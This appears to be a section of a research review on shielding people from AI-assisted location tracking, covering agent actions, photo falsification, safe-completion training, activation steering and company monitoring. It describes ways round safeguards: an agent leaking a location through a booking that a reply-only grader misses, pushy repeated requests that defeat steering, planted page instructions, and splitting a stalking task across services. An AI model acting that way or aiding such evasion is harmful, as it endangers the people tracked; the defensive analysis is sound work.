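Agents create another problem, because they can use information without telling the user what they found. Suppose Nora's former boyfriend asks his agent to book him a table near wherever she will be on Tuesday. The agent could read the club's results, reserve a table at a café beside the track for half past eight, and reply only that it has made a booking. A grader who reads only the reply will find no location in it, but the former boyfriend can see from the booking where and when to look for her.

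Tan and colleagues gave their agent simulated tools but scored only its written answers, leaving memory and tool use to future work. *MPCI-Bench* includes records of agents' actions, and Wang and Zhang found that models leaked sensitive information from images more often than from text. A test of location requests should also record agents' actions, including every search, saved note, message and booking, and check whether any of them reveals to the requester where and when the target can be found. It should also count the tasks an agent finishes safely. If a friend wants to send Nora flowers, an agent could give her address to the florist without showing it to the friend. A score that penalized every address lookup would count this as a failure.

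## Protections other than refusal

A refusal protects Nora only if the requester asks a model that refuses. She can also change a photo before she posts it, and her club can publish less. A developer can train a model to give vaguer answers, and a company can look for dangerous users after they have made their requests. None of these measures protects everyone, and each has a drawback for somebody.

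### Changing the photo before posting it

If Nora blurs the church tower, she removes one clue, but a model may still find the place from the others. Shi and colleagues built GeoShift to make the model guess a false location. GeoShift uses an AI model to identify features that would be hard to change, such as the climate, the terrain and how built-up the area is. The AI model then picks a false location that shares those features and plans replacements for a few of the small details that reveal the real one. An image editor changes only those details. GeoShift can also add a faint watermark naming the false location.

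In one example, GeoShift moved the apparent location of a photo of a historic ship from San Diego to Sydney. It changed the ship's name, two other pieces of text and the flag, and added a watermark.

GeoShift cut the share of 525 photos that Gemini 3 Flash placed within a kilometer of their true location from 25.71% to 3.81%. The share placed within 25 kilometers fell from 58.48% to 12.00%. Erasing the details without replacing them was much less effective. Against GPT-5-mini, erasing them lowered the one-kilometer share from 16.95% to 10.86%, while GeoShift lowered it to 2.48%. Protecting a photo cost about 6 cents and took 36 seconds.

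The researchers also tested attackers who know how GeoShift works. These attackers had the model match the photo's overall look, discard conflicting clues, or give three guesses instead of one. Three guesses worked best, with at least one falling within a kilometer of the true location for 9.02% of the protected photos. Comparing this with the 25.71% for the original photos slightly understates GeoShift's protection, since three guesses would also have located more of the originals.

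In the main test, 65% of GeoShift's failures happened because the model detected that the edited clues didn't fit the rest of the scene. In the other failures, the photos had distinctive combinations of details that worked like landmarks. Better models will presumably detect more of the edits, and a photo that Nora protects today may stay online for years.

The attackers in these tests had only the photo. If a model placed Nora's balcony in another country, her former boyfriend would see the mistake and could tell the model where to look. Shi and colleagues also didn't test several photos of the same place. If GeoShift moved each of Nora's breakfast photos to a different country, the contradictions would expose the edits. The researchers suggest choosing one false location for all the photos.

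A more basic objection is that GeoShift falsifies the picture. Nora's friends may not care what the sign at the tram stop says, but changing it makes the photo much less useful as evidence, for example to journalists checking where something happened. If the edits name a real street, they could also send a stalker to a stranger's home. Shi and colleagues mention a milder option, a program that only warns people when a photo reveals a lot.

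In the tests, GeoShift sent every photo to a Google image editor, which is a privacy risk in itself. Even the version that planned its edits on a local computer did this, and it gave weaker protection, with Gemini 3 Flash placing 9.33% of the photos within a kilometer. GeoShift also protects people only in photos they edit themselves, so it can't help with a picture that Nora's friend posts or with her race results.

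### Publishing less

Image files can contain metadata, hidden information such as the time, the camera model and sometimes the coordinates. Of 49 images that Chen and colleagues' profiling agent collected, seven still had metadata. A website can remove metadata automatically when someone uploads a file, which takes almost no effort and protects people who have never heard of metadata. But a model can still work out the location from the picture itself, as in Shi and colleagues' tests, which used photos without metadata.

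Chen and colleagues also want publishers to stop linking people's profiles automatically, and to print initials where a full name isn't necessary. They didn't test these measures, but a link on a homepage led their agent to one volunteer's hobby account and weekly commute.

If Nora's club listed her as "N. F." in its results, a stranger searching for her name would no longer find them, but her former boyfriend would recognize the initials. Showing the results only to members would protect her better, although other runners might miss being able to share theirs.

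People can also ask publishers to take pages down. Chen and colleagues helped some volunteers write erasure requests, using the agent's report as evidence of what each page exposed. Publishers removed the original pages and the copies on other sites, though the paper doesn't give the number of requests. People can only ask for the removal of pages they know about, and three quarters of the volunteers found information that someone had published without their consent.

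Planting text on one's own page to confuse an agent almost never worked in tests. Across four models, instructions to ignore the task, false facts, and both together each worked no more than 0.23% of the time.

### Giving a vaguer answer

A developer can add a standing instruction against invading people's privacy, but this may do little once an agent has split the work into steps. A single step, such as rating how relevant a web page is, looks like ordinary office work. Chen and colleagues tested such an instruction on four models at four stages of profiling. GPT-4o failed to complete 6.88% of the steps in one stage, and the instruction blocked nothing in the other 15 combinations of model and stage. That figure may be too high, because the researchers also counted badly formatted output as a success for the instruction.

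Another approach is to train the model to consider how much harm its answer could do, not just what the request seems to be for. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. OpenAI had trained earlier models, such as o3, either to comply or to refuse. The researchers gave o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting a fireworks material. It fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the one that sounded suspicious.

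Under the newer method, called safe completion, a model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer without the dangerous details, and a refusal that offers an alternative. In the second stage of training, each answer earns a reward

$$r = h \times s$$

where $h$ is how helpful the answer is and $s$ is how safe it is, both from 0 to 1. The helpfulness score includes indirect help, such as suggesting a safer way to reach the same goal. The table gives invented scores for four answers to a stranger who asks where Nora will be on Tuesday.

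| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the track and the time | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses and adds nothing | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Declines and suggests writing to her through the club | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Says she will probably be running with her club | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |

The last answer earns the highest reward, although a stalker could look up the club's timetable and find Nora. The method therefore protects her only if the safety score reflects what a requester could do with a partial answer.

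Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers judged 90% of the answers from the model trained on safe completions to be safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. The reviewers found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

The evidence on location is much weaker. The human reviewers saw only requests related to illicit behavior. A larger automatic test included requests to locate people, but Yuan and colleagues don't report those results separately. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports no statistically significant change from o3 on its standard tests involving personal data. In Yang and colleagues' photo tests, GPT-5 gave too much detail more often than o3 did. Safe completion may have improved answers in general without teaching the model how precisely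 to describe a location.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) adds an explanation and constructive alternatives to the refusal. This seems to suit a stranger's question about Nora's whereabouts on Tuesday better than a vaguer answer would, because it is hard to think of a safe partial answer. A vaguer answer is better for an ordinary holiday photo, because the name of the city may be all the user wanted.

### Steering a model toward the right level of detail

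A model represents a photo and a question internally as a long list of numbers. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, from October 2026, found that these numbers contain information about how exact the answer should be, even when the model then gives too much or too little detail.

The method first uses labeled photos to find the direction in which the numbers change as the right answer becomes less exact. It then scores a new photo by

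$$u = (x-\bar{x})\cdot a$$

where $x$ is the model's list of numbers just before it answers, $\bar{x}$ is the average list for the labeled photos, and $a$ is the direction. Two cutoffs turn the score into one of three levels: withhold the place, name at most the city, or allow the exact location.

As the model writes its answer, the method adds $\alpha v$ to the model's internal numbers $x$. The vector $v$ is the typical difference in these numbers between vague (or exact) answers and answers at the middle level, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. If the photo calls for the middle level, the method changes nothing. It needs no retraining, and it lowered scores on general tests by less than three points in 11 of 12 cases.

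The researchers tested it on 243 of the photos that Yang and colleagues had labeled. The table shows the results without and with steering.

| Model | Right level | Too much detail | Too little detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 39.9% → 54.1% | 23.0% → 16.9% | 37.0% → 28.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 47.3% → 58.5% | 43.6% → 30.7% | 9.1% → 10.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 38.7% → 54.3% | 40.7% → 28.0% | 20.6% → 17.7% |
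| InstructBLIP 7B | 33.0% → 54.1% | 26.2% → 18.8% | 40.8% → 27.1% |

Accuracy rose for all four models, and both kinds of error fell for three of them. For Qwen3.5-4B, answers with too little detail became slightly more common, but the rise was only about four photos and could be chance. More disappointingly, steering this model worked less well than telling it in words which level of detail to use, which put 65.4% of its answers at the right level.

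The steered models still made many dangerous mistakes. They revealed the country or a more exact location for 33% to 54% of the photos whose location they should have withheld.

Steering could also make the model reveal more when the requester pressed for detail. After up to four increasingly specific requests, Qwen2.5-VL gave too much detail for 56.4% of photos with steering, compared with 30.9% without it. The pushy wording probably changed the score $u$, so the method steered the model toward exact answers when it should have steered it away from them. Including pushy requests when recalculating the direction and cutoffs lowered the figure to 33.3%, but the researchers knew in advance which wordings the test would use.

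### Monitoring accounts and reporting users

A company can still act against a user after they make a request. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, a small team reviews conversations that suggest a user plans to harm others. The reviewers can ban the user, and may refer the case to police if they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm. OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to police, to respect users' privacy.

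Unlike a refusal, a report can lead to a warning for the target. After OpenAI reported Darren Zhou, officers went to check that his former girlfriend was safe, according to IT之家.

The reviewers can also fail to report someone dangerous. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned a user in June 2025 but didn't tell the police. Canadian police allege that this person later killed eight people. After the attack, OpenAI found that the user had a second account, so the ban had not kept them off ChatGPT. Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* explains that the company has since lowered its threshold for reporting, so that a credible threat no longer has to include a target, means and time.

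A lower threshold catches more dangerous people but also more harmless ones. Suppose that 10 of a million users are planning violence. An automatic filter catches nine of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, or about 1,000 people. If reviewers then report all nine and clear 99% of the rest, they will also report about ten harmless people, so more than half of the reports will be false alarms. The reviewers will also have read the private conversations of about 1,000 people who had done nothing wrong.

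The real error rate of referrals to police is unknown. OpenAI announced on October 30, 2026 that it had made over 200 referrals in the third quarter, but it gave no breakdown (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026) and no baseline for comparison (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). The company plans to publish regular reports from early 2027. These would be much more useful if they included how many referrals involved stalking and how many turned out to be mistaken.

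*Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic reported two conversations to police within six weeks without publishing a threshold for doing so.

Some false alarms are easy to foresee, because people write violent fiction and express anger they will never act on. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the company trains ChatGPT to distinguish these from real threats. Futurism raised the possibility that someone could impersonate another person and type threats to get police to raid that person's home. A stalker could do this to his victim. A victim who writes furiously about her stalker might also attract a reviewer's attention.

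Even accurate monitoring reduces users' privacy. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that one person who did this work for OpenAI felt as if she read people's diaries for a living, and that the tiny team can't keep up. 爱范儿 warns that people who fear surveillance may hide the thoughts they most need help with. It adds that US law lets companies voluntarily disclose users' conversations in an emergency but sets no specific safety standard for doing so.

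A stalker who never mentions his intentions might still stand out if he made thirty requests about the same woman in a month. A company could look for that pattern, but it would also find biographers, worried relatives and victims keeping track of their stalkers.

### What one developer can't control

Someone blocked by a safeguard in one model can switch to another. Users can download open-weight models such as Llama 4 and run them themselves, so the developer can't monitor or ban anyone. Users can also leave out any added filter or steering and retrain the model to refuse less. All four models in the steering study are open-weight, so steering protects people only when whoever runs the model chooses to use it.

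People can also get around a chatbot's safeguards by using specialized tools. Geolocation programs such as PIGEON have no general ability to recognize dangerous requests. A company such as GeoSpy's maker can restrict its customers, but other companies may not. A requester can also divide the work among services, using one to locate a photo, another to find an address and a third to summarize a club's timetable. No single company would then see enough to recognize what the requester was doing.

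Safeguards can still help despite these limits, because the alternatives may take more effort or work less well. When Chen and colleagues ran their profiling agent on Qwen3 Coder, an open-weight model, it found about 19 facts per person, of which 78% were correct. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it found about five times as many, and 93% were correct. Newer open-weight models have probably narrowed that gap, but a person still has to know that they exist, set them up and connect them to the web, which someone acting on impulse may not do.

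Safeguards that make each search take longer hinder forecasting a person's movements more than finding their address. A stalker needs to find an address only once, but he has to keep searching to follow a routine that changes. An extra hour per search would barely delay finding the address, but it might make weekly checks too much trouble.

This helps least against a determined former partner, who may be willing to spend that hour every week. Nora's best protection from him may be to leave fewer traces, because even a model without safeguards can't use race results that her club never published.
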